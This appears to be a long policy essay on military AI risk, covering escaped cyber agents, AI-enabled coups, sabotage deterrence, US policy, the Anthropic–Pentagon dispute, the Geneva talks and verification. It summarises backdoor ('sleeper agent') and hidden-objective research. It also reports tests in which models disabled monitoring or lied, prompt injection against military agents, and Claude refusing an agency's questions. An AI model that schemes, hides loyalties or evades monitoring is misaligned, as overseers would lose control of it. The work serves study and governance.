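Suppose each copy makes one new copy a week. If defenders remove 60% of all copies each week, 10,000 copies shrink to about 1,100 in ten weeks. If they remove only 40%, the number grows to about 62,000. Dubber and Lazar are right that defenders could never be certain they had found the last copy, but they could still keep the number low.

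The main precedents are two computer worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya. According to Dubber and Lazar, they caused more than $14 billion in damage worldwide, although each was only a few hundred kilobytes and could not adapt. The worms are good evidence that software can spread far without anyone directing it, but weaker evidence about AI agents, because a capable language model can be a million times larger and needs expensive processors.

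Dubber and Lazar reply that hackers have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies without anyone noticing in time, and that an agent would not need a full copy on every machine. But moving a large file once is easier to hide than running a model for months, because running it uses electricity and processors that somebody pays for. Dubber and Lazar admit that splitting a model across distant machines would slow it down, but they expect a well-funded state to solve this within a few years. That forecast is conjecture, though smaller and more efficient models would make the problem easier to solve.

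The amount of harm a cyber agent could cause is also conjecture. Dubber and Lazar's definition of catastrophe includes the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, far fewer than the million that Maas and colleagues require. A cyber agent would probably have to cut off power or water across large areas for weeks to kill that many. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours by operating the switches manually.

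Dubber and Lazar recommend keeping manual controls of this kind, dividing networks into separate sections, and never giving cyber agents to proxy groups. Manual controls and divided networks would be worth paying for even if no agent ever escaped, because they also limit what ordinary hackers can do.

### Giving a misaligned system an arsenal

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Dubber and Lazar complain that the literature on AI safety is vague about how such a system would do large-scale damage. It could use weapons that armed forces had already put under its control, such as drones. Without that access, it would need money, factories and human helpers to obtain weapons, and people might notice it at any stage.

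The usual reply is that armed forces separate their most sensitive networks from the internet and supervise their weapons closely. Nuclear weapons also have crews and physical controls. Dubber and Lazar accept much of this for physical weapons. A rogue drone or ship soon runs out of fuel, ammunition and spare parts, so they consider losing control of one "more like an industrial accident" than a catastrophe.

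Separating networks helps keep intruders out, but it doesn't protect against faults in software that the military installs itself. The US military ran commercial language models inside Maven during the war with Iran, so a hidden flaw in one of them would already have been inside the network. If ten thousand drones shared such a flaw, an accident would involve many of them. But the drones couldn't attack again until people recharged and rearmed them.

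Close supervision is also less reliable in practice than in theory. Staff reportedly ignored warnings about the target data before the strike on Minab, and an analyst in Hawaii reportedly passed on a chatbot's mistake as intelligence. Neither case is known to have involved a machine with aims of its own, but staff who miss ordinary mistakes would probably also fail to notice a system that was trying to deceive them.

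In late 2024, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models, reported that several leading models sometimes disabled monitoring or lied to their developers when given a goal that conflicted with the developers' wishes. The researchers had designed the tests to elicit this behaviour. There is no public evidence of similar behaviour in a deployed military system, so the argument about arsenals relies on a small amount of observed behaviour and a good deal of conjecture.

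### When an enemy gives the orders

An adversary could hijack a military machine even if the machine has no goals of its own. In 2011 Iran displayed an almost intact American RQ-170 spy drone and claimed that its engineers had used false navigation signals to make the drone land. American officials blamed a malfunction, and outsiders still cannot tell who was right.

The theft of cyberweapons is better documented. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency, and the makers of WannaCry and NotPetya used one of them. Dubber and Lazar warn that a thief could also reuse a cyber agent by rebuilding it from its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, without the rest of the original system.

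Language models also receive instructions and information in the same form, so an enemy can hide a command in a document and the model may obey it. Researchers have demonstrated this many times with commercial assistants. A military agent searching an enemy's files could read commands that the enemy had planted there.

The risk of hijacking is therefore better supported by observed behaviour than the risk of an agent escaping by itself. But the proven cases involve ordinary hacking tools and office assistants, and they apply to AI weapons only by analogy.

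### Soldiers who cannot refuse

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and planned to storm the Russian parliament in Moscow. Officers of the elite Alpha unit refused to take part, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to govern and workers to keep the economy going. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, that AI could remove this check on power. If AI did these jobs, a leader would need the cooperation of far fewer people, including for mass repression.

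A head of state could openly procure military AI built to follow the leader's orders even when they break the law. In a largely automated force, whoever controlled the command chain would control the weapons, with no officers in between to object. The leader would not need to automate the whole force, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stayed out. Such systems might seem harmless at first, because armies are supposed to obey civilian leaders.

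A coup becomes easier as the number of people it needs falls. Suppose it needs ten commanders and each has an 80% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is about 11%. If AI reduces the number needed to two, the chance rises to 64%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real officers often wait to see what others do.

A *hidden loyalty* would be harder to notice. A company executive or a few engineers could train a model to behave normally in tests but to serve them at a decisive moment. If an army bought the model, these insiders would have influence over the army's weapons without holding any military rank. They might also keep an AI to themselves that is much better than anyone else's at planning a coup or breaking into military networks.

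For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 but to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. In a later Anthropic experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), four teams looked for a concealed aim in a model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the team that could only question the model did not. A defence ministry that bought a model without access to its weights and training data would face the same limits as the team that failed.

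Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, to audit the models for hidden loyalties and to protect them from tampering. They recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person can direct enough of it to seize power.

An automated coup is probably not imminent. No army appears close to replacing its soldiers in this way. Today's drones cannot arrest a cabinet or run a ministry, and the people who arm and repair them can still refuse. But these limits are a weaker reason to delay safeguards, which a government could find hard to add once one person controlled the system.

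Soldiers are also an unreliable check. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The army removed him, and other units carried out the massacre. A machine that refused unlawful orders might protect a constitution better than soldiers do.

But such a machine would need to judge which orders were lawful, even when two people might each claim to be president after a disputed election. Commanders would probably regard a refusal as a loss of control. The usual remedy is to make machines obey their operators more reliably, but that would also make them more useful to an operator planning a coup. Requiring several people to approve important orders would reduce both dangers, though it would sacrifice some of the speed that armies want from AI.

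If coup plotters relied on machines because too few people would help them, they would also have few people to supervise the machines. The coup could then end with a misaligned system in control instead of the plotters.

People have stopped coups by refusing to take part, and researchers have built hidden loyalties into AI models in laboratory experiments. It is still conjecture that someone could use such models to automate a seizure of power, without relying on people who might refuse.

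### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Governments may fear that a rival country will gain the same sort of power over them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that states would threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking a dominant lead in AI. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

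Under this arrangement, a state that saw a rival bidding for dominance could start with covert interference and move on to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres. If these failed, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Neither side would make such a bid because each would expect the other to respond this way. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claimed that MAIM already described relations between the leading AI powers. They also proposed ways to make it safer, such as building data centres away from cities and agreeing on inspections.

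States would first need to be able to tell when a rival had gone too far. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, objects that this line comes dangerously late and that companies will approach it gradually. An AI that helps programmers today may do more of the research each month, and no single month may clearly justify an attack. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* likewise contrasts the scheme with nuclear deterrence, which has a clear red line.

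Inspections would help, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to obtain them partly by threatening sabotage. MIRI points out that this plan is circular if a state needs inspections to know when its threat applies.

Satellites can find large data centres, but they cannot detect a better algorithm. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American officials in January 2025 because the Chinese company had developed it with much less money and equipment than its American rivals used. Spies can therefore misjudge a rival's progress, but this example does not show that a country could overtake every competitor in secret, since a project on that scale might still need a lot of visible equipment.

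Errors in either direction could be disastrous. In a hypothetical from AI Frontiers, the United States sabotages China because it mistakes a stockpile of chips for a bid for superintelligence, when China is only preparing a national cloud service. Leaders might act on such weak evidence because the formula for striking first, p > a / b, can set a low threshold. Here p is the chance that a rival succeeds, a is the harm a state would suffer from sabotaging the rival, including retaliation, and b is the harm it would suffer if the rival succeeded. Under this formula, if a is 40 and b is 1,000, the state should attack once it puts p above 4%.

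Even a visible red line needs a credible threat behind it. MIRI argues that sabotage would usually delay a project without stopping it. Engineers can restart training from a saved copy, and damage to one data centre leaves others running. Stuxnet, the best-known act of technical sabotage, probably damaged only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both sides kept going.

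A delay might still be enough to deter a state that wanted to dominate its rivals. If its lead was only six months, a six-month setback would remove the advantage. But a delay would not prevent anyone from building a dangerous system later, so this argument supports MAIM much more as a defence against domination than against losing control of AI.

The historical record does not make the threat look very credible between nuclear powers. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb, but they did not, and China tested one in 1964. Both cases are only analogies. In 2025, MIRI asked why states were not already going beyond export controls and using threats or sabotage to slow their rivals' AI.

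It is even less certain whether sabotage could stay limited. An escalation ladder gives the other side a chance to back down at each step, and a strike would kill fewer people if data centres were in remote areas. But MIRI argues that if covert attacks only cause delays, states will have to threaten broader harm to deter a determined rival. A missile strike on a data centre would also be an attack on a country's territory, and its leaders might not know whether more targets would be hit.

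Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend MAIM by restating the argument that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into lasting dominance. If they are right, governments will face threats of sabotage whether or not anyone endorses MAIM, and the practical task is to make those threats less dangerous. Their premise is plausible, but it is a prediction about how leaders would act in a situation that has never occurred.

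MIRI would move the red line to an earlier stage that outsiders can observe more easily, such as making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. This would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Two proposals from RAND researchers put less weight on attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the United States more resilient, so that a rival would have less to gain from a conflict over AI. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

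If resilience cut the loss a rival's success would cause from 1,000 to 200, the threshold for an attack would rise from 4% to 20% under the formula for striking first. Nobody knows how to measure these losses, or whether any preparation would protect a country against a superintelligent system.

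## What limits do governments and AI companies accept, and can they be checked?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Armed forces must follow the general law of armed conflict, and beyond that they mostly follow policies that their own governments wrote and can change. Some AI companies set conditions in their contracts, but in 2026 the US Defense Department moved to exclude a company that insisted on two such conditions. Outsiders can check very few of these limits.

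### Legal review of new weapons

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member countries to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. The protocol sets no method for these reviews, lets each government judge its own weapons, and does not require governments to publish the results.

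Such reviews work better for a type of shell than for a recognition model that engineers retrain every few weeks. The protocol gives no test for when an update counts as a new weapon.

In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the military to approve counter-drone systems faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish a weapon review within ten days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. The hurry is reasonable, because soldiers are exposed to drones while they wait for these systems. But someone must decide which changes are material, and the effects of retraining a model may not be obvious until it is tested again.

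### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, and the Defense Department last revised it in January 2023. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for instructions. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, testers must evaluate it again.

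Autonomous weapons covered by the directive also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need".

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. It also excludes cyber operations, so it would not require approval for the self-directing cyber agents that worry Dubber and Lazar.

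Congress has some ways to check these limits. The department must tell it about changes to the directive and about waivers, and must report every year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Committees can use these reports to question officials, but much of the content may stay classified.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Donald Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The deadline was 3 September, but no public report of a new version had appeared by early December. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the order could signal a major change in policy.

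The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also says that AI adopted for national security must be controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. Read strictly, this requirement would rule out a drone that nobody can communicate with after launch.

The military's targeting doctrine gives a clearer sign of where policy may go. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision the military approved in April without announcing it. The document foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and says clear ethical guidelines are needed, but does not provide them. A department official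 responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true because the doctrine's new chapter is about the future and the official was describing the present.

### What auditors found

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported on ten of the Defense Department's more than 300 AI projects. It surveyed one official from each project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. The office that manages education on these guidelines had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February.

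Ten officials cannot represent 300 projects, and some of the ten projects were at an early stage. The guidelines are also a non-binding memo. Still, the audit is rare independent evidence, and it suggests that the department does not always know whether it is following them.

Meanwhile, the department is reorganising to use more autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a plan to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, with initial operations by 1 October 2027. The memo, dated 30 November, says the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

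### China's stated position

In 2018 China told the Geneva talks that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its position paper listed five features of such a weapon: it is lethal, it needs no human involvement at any stage, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations.

If the ban applies only to weapons with all five features, it would cover almost nothing. It would not cover a soldier-hunting drone that has no radio link but whose software stays fixed after launch, or a learning weapon with an off switch. In 2022 China proposed separating "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones, which sounds closer to what many other states want. But a state that keeps the narrow definition can support a ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to build.

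### Anthropic's two exceptions

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department. The department later sought to use Claude for "all lawful uses". According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* (2026), Anthropic objected to two of these uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Negotiations broke down, and on 27 February 2026 Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He issued the formal determination on 3 March. The designation restricts the department's own use of Claude and stops contractors from using it in their work for the department.

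Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* quotes him as saying that they "may prove critical for our national defense" and reports that he offered to help make them more reliable. He objected that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Weak results in recent tests of target-detection software give his objection some support, although the tests did not include Claude.

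The department argued that a supplier should not limit lawful military operations, and that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. It had some evidence for these concerns. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

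The department had a reasonable case for buying from someone else, because a commander cannot rely on software that might stop helping halfway through a mission. That is a much weaker reason for telling contractors what they may use. Anthropic's exception for autonomous weapons should also have made little difference to the department at the time, if its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets", as the official told Bloomberg. The targeting doctrine suggests that the department wanted to remain free to let AI do so later.

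### Two courts, two answers

The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found one designation unlawful and ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

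The rulings differ mainly over motive. The law in the California case applies only to a supplier with hostile intentions, and the judge found none. The majority in Washington held that the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, requires only that Claude be a risk, whatever Anthropic intended. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) names Gregory Katsas as the author of the majority opinion. Steptoe explains that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent read a requirement of malice into both laws.

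Part of the majority's reasoning could apply to any AI company. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was delivered. The court still thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every developer trains its models and most send updates, so the company's disagreement with the department and the record of refusals must have mattered a great deal. Otherwise, the same argument would exclude its competitors.

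Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They described the process as "conclusion first and justification later", noting that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before the formal determination. The dates support their suspicion, but the department may have done work in private before the announcement.

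In the latest reported step, the government asked the court on 18 November to deny a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Until Anthropic wins, contractors that use Claude in federal work risk breaching their contracts.

Trump's June memorandum puts further pressure on suppliers by directing agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text, which is less direct, requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or prevent the use of AI that soldiers depend on, but does not specify whether a written exception in a contract counts.

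### OpenAI's terms

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI revealed its own agreement with the department. Under the terms that Transformer described in March, the department may not use OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" or for high-stakes decisions that require a person's approval. OpenAI planned to enforce these limits by keeping its models in the cloud and by running classifiers, programs that screen how people use a model.

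The agreement requires a human to stay in control only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09, the policy the agreement mentions, requires human judgement but does not require a person to approve each attack. The department could change what the agreement requires by changing the directive, unless the contract specifies the older version.

The argument for the cloud rule is that a drone being jammed has to decide quickly, so the software that steers it must run on board. If OpenAI's models run only in distant data centres, the drone cannot rely on them in the final seconds.

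This is correct, but a model can shape an attack long before the final seconds. In the morning, an OpenAI model in the cloud could analyse satellite images, divide a town into search areas, and assign each of 100 drones a type of vehicle to look for. The drones could then lose their links and attack using small onboard detectors. The OpenAI model would have determined where the drones searched and for what, without being aboard any of them. Transformer describes a similar arrangement in Ukraine, where a cheap computer on the drone judges whether something is a target and the cloud handles the rest. Anthropic also rejected the distinction between cloud and onboard models, according to a report in The Atlantic that Transformer cites, because armed forces will want to keep drones connected to the most powerful models for as long as they can.

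OpenAI also probably could not detect a breach. A source familiar with the negotiations told The Verge that classifiers could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a decision to attack, and that OpenAI could not block an action the government considered legal. The source is anonymous and the full contract is not public, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly made a similar point to staff, saying that the company does not get to make operational decisions.

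OpenAI's terms therefore put much firmer limits on where the model runs than on what it does. Anthropic's exceptions concerned use, so violations would also have been hard to detect on a classified network. A company may still learn of a forbidden use if the customer asks for help or someone leaks it.

### The proposals before Geneva

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single government can block any decision.

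Most supporters of a treaty want it in two parts. One part would ban weapons that nobody can use lawfully, such as those whose effects the user cannot predict or control. The Red Cross would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other part would allow the remaining weapons under restrictions, for instance by limiting the type of target, the area and the length of the mission, and by requiring that a person be able to intervene. Ships could still use guns to defend against missiles under such a treaty, but releasing a swarm over a city would be illegal.

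The expert group that met for preparatory work in September 2026 agreed on a description of autonomous weapons. But Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls its report heavily watered down and blames those two governments for gradually weakening the text. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgement of the result is partisan. His account of the November conference agrees with news reports on the main events.

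Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the conference to start negotiations on a binding protocol. A clear majority supported finishing the negotiations by 2028, and a dozen states preferred a one-year deadline. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting them.

### How the wording changed overnight

On the first day of the conference, Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations got round this by talking informally. Løvold's account follows the text from then on.

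| Time | Wording under discussion | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | The majority's proposal |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | All the operative parts were in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | New rules would come only "where appropriate" |
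| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The result no longer had to be a protocol |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The text no longer mentioned binding force |
| About 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone |

Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30. Experts will report back in 2028.

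The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter least, though it attracted the most attention. In 2019, on a proposal from Russia, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which produced a binding treaty. Losing the word "protocol" mattered more, because an "instrument" can be either a treaty or a set of optional guidelines. States can still choose a treaty in 2028 if nobody objects.

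Russia reportedly said its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to an NPR report cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

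Governments' motives are harder to establish than their positions. The Associated Press report carried by WFTV attributes Russian and American resistance to a wish for more freedom to develop these weapons. Russia is fighting a war in which drones cause many of the casualties, so it has an obvious reason to avoid restrictions. South Korea and Israel also face armed enemies nearby. Some officials may sincerely believe that existing law is enough, which would explain why they prefer to "clarify" and "codify" it rather than add new prohibitions.

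Brazil, Ireland, Belgium and Austria softened their demands in the last hours of the talks because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. This kept the talks going, but each concession went to governments that could still veto the final outcome. The four countries might have done better to hold a vote in another forum.

### Routes outside the CCW

Governments have written weapons treaties without the major powers. In 1997 a group of states left the consensus talks and agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines, and another group did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. The General Assembly could also open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. About 130 countries have in some form supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to Transformer, so there are probably enough votes to do so.

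More than 160 countries joined the landmine treaty, and they destroyed tens of millions of stored mines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons might similarly restrain countries at peace but lose members as soon as war seemed likely. It could still make the weapons harder to export and give banks and engineers a reason to refuse to support them.

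Powerful states are more willing to join voluntary declarations because these demand less of them. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which calls for legal reviews, testing and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states endorsed it, but China and Russia did not. The declaration includes no inspections or penalties, so it is most useful to governments that already want to behave well and need a list of good practices.

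The United States and China also talk directly. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and in November of that year their presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits any weapon, but the channel could help after an accident at sea or a cyberattack that nobody ordered.

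### A treaty or agreements between rivals

Researchers who worry about catastrophe disagree about which of these routes deserves the most effort. The Future of Life Institute wants a binding treaty. Its founder, Max Tegmark, complained after the conference that consensus had produced "an empty agreement". The institute's argument applies well to the cheap drones that Aguirre fears, because a ban would have to come before mass production spread them to governments and militias that want to massacre civilians.

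Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* advises donors to put their money elsewhere. It makes three connected arguments:

- The worst outcomes would come from war between major powers, including nuclear war, and autonomous weapons and decision-support systems could both make such a war more likely.
- The largest organisations already campaign on humanitarian grounds, so research on strategic risks is short of money and people.
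- A binding ban is hard to achieve, and donors should concentrate on the few states most likely to build and use these systems.

It recommends *confidence-building measures* instead of a ban. These reduce danger through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea, without either side giving up any ships. A modern version could set distances for uncrewed boats or require each side to give notice of tests.

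The Geneva result supports the third argument, because the countries with the most advanced weapons resisted even a promise to negotiate. But hostility between rivals makes smaller agreements harder too. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. They suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, and that confidence-building could begin first.

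Founders Pledge has the better order of priorities for reducing the risk of a million or more deaths. Most ways that many people could die involve a war between powerful states, and a treaty that those states don't join would leave their forces unchanged. But its approach would do little for people whose own government turns drones on them, because that government has no rival to reassure. A ban on weapons that target people could at least make suppliers hesitate. Donors can support both approaches, though the same few diplomats often have to work on both.

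### The same drone after an update

An agreement that limits autonomy is hard to verify by inspecting weapons, because autonomy can depend on software alone. For example, an attack drone's software might use its camera to find a truck, send a picture to an operator by radio, and wait for approval. A programmer can make the drone autonomous by removing the approval step. The army can send this change to 10,000 drones overnight, and they will look the same as they did when an inspector photographed them.

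Arms control has usually relied on physical differences, but no instrument can measure whether a drone will wait for permission. Fujimoto and Benz, of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describe how inspectors checked a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different numbers of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from a missile.

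A few signs of autonomy are physical. A drone with no receiver cannot take orders in flight, which is why investigators in Zaporizhzhia paid so much attention to missing antennas. But a drone with an antenna may still operate without using it. A treaty could require every attack drone to carry a working link and an off switch, and inspectors could check that both exist. Inspectors would have no way to verify that soldiers would leave the link on, and soldiers facing jammers would have good reason not to rely on it.

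### Inspecting software

Fujimoto and Benz propose that countries agree on which parts of a military AI system others may inspect, such as its weights, code, training data and logs. The terms would have to protect secrets, because revealing a detector's weights would help an enemy design camouflage against it.

Even full access might not be enough to verify compliance. Inspectors could check whether a system's code asks for an operator's approval, but judging how a neural network would behave in a crisis is much harder. Fujimoto and Benz report that methods for understanding such networks from the inside are not yet mature enough to persuade all experts. They also point out that a model might behave well only when it appears to be under test.

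Random checks could show whether an army's drones run the version that inspectors approved. Suppose 1% of a large stock secretly carries different software. If inspectors examine *n* drones at random, the chance of finding at least one altered drone is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance of detection is about 63% if inspectors check 100 drones and 95% if they check 300. Checking 300 is feasible, but these figures assume that the army shows inspectors its whole stock and cannot change the software between visits. If prohibited software takes an hour to install, an army can pass every inspection and install it when the war begins. Software inspections are therefore better at revealing what an army practises in peacetime than at preventing it from using prohibited software in battle.

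The kind of logs an investigator would need at Minab could also show, after an attack, that a state had broken a treaty. Engineers know how to build logs that show later changes, so tampering is a smaller problem than losing the log. An attack drone usually destroys itself, and its log is lost unless the drone transmits it before impact, which it cannot do without a communications link. The state that owns the log also decides whether to hand it over.

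### Counting computers, drones and kilometres

Fujimoto and Benz also want researchers to study limits on computing power for military AI. Large computers are easier to count than lines of code. They suggest that the amount of computing power may be a better guide to danger in military systems than in AI generally, and call for experiments to test this.

Limiting military computing looks more promising for large planning models than for drones. The detectors in today's attack drones run on small computers that anyone can buy, so a limit strict enough to affect them would also affect hobbyists and car makers. A limit on large models would have to cover AI companies as well as militaries, because the US military uses commercial models, such as Claude and Grok, that companies train for civilian customers.

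Limits on the number of drones would directly reduce the danger of mass killing, and two million drones are harder to hide than two thousand. But many of Ukraine's drone makers could work from an ordinary warehouse, so inspectors would have no list of sites to visit like the few dozen bases where they could count missiles. Any limit would also have to distinguish armed drones from the millions that farmers and photographers use, when the only difference may be an explosive charge and some new software.

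Range is easier to check because it depends on a drone's battery or fuel, weight and wings, which engineers can measure on a single captured or displayed example. Governments have limited weapons by range before, in the 1987 treaty covering ground-launched missiles that flew between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. For small drones, the limit would have to apply to whatever carries them, because short-range drones can be launched close to their targets, as Ukraine did in June 2025 from lorries parked near Russian bomber bases. Controls on large carrier drones might slow an attack on another country's cities, but not a government's attack on its own people.

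Each of these checks works better on equipment than on behaviour. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that countries might do best to insist that their adversaries keep people in charge of their weapons. Even a hostile officer can be asked to explain himself and may hesitate to kill. This gives rivals a shared reason to accept human control, but it doesn't give them a way to confirm that the other side is maintaining it.

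### Calling the other side

An incident hotline avoids most of the verification problem because it does not limit what either side can build or deploy. If an uncrewed boat fires by mistake, the government that owns it can order nearby boats to hold fire, then use the hotline to tell the other side and ask for time to investigate. Both governments gain from this even if they distrust each other's weapons, and neither has to reveal its code.

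Fujimoto and Benz cite the researcher Chris Meserole, who argues that it would be extremely difficult to calm tensions after an AI accident that looks like aggression. A government can explain a human error and remove the officer responsible. If software fails, the government's engineers may not know the cause for weeks, and it cannot promise that the other copies of the software, perhaps 10,000 of them, are safe. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that governments should agree on how to communicate before they deploy autonomous weapons.

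Such an agreement could require the caller to disclose within the first hour which system fired, whether anyone ordered it, and how the owner will stop the rest. Handing over part of the log would make the explanation easier to believe, although the other side might suspect a forgery. Grounding every drone of the same type would be more convincing, because the owner loses the use of them and satellites may be able to see that they are grounded.

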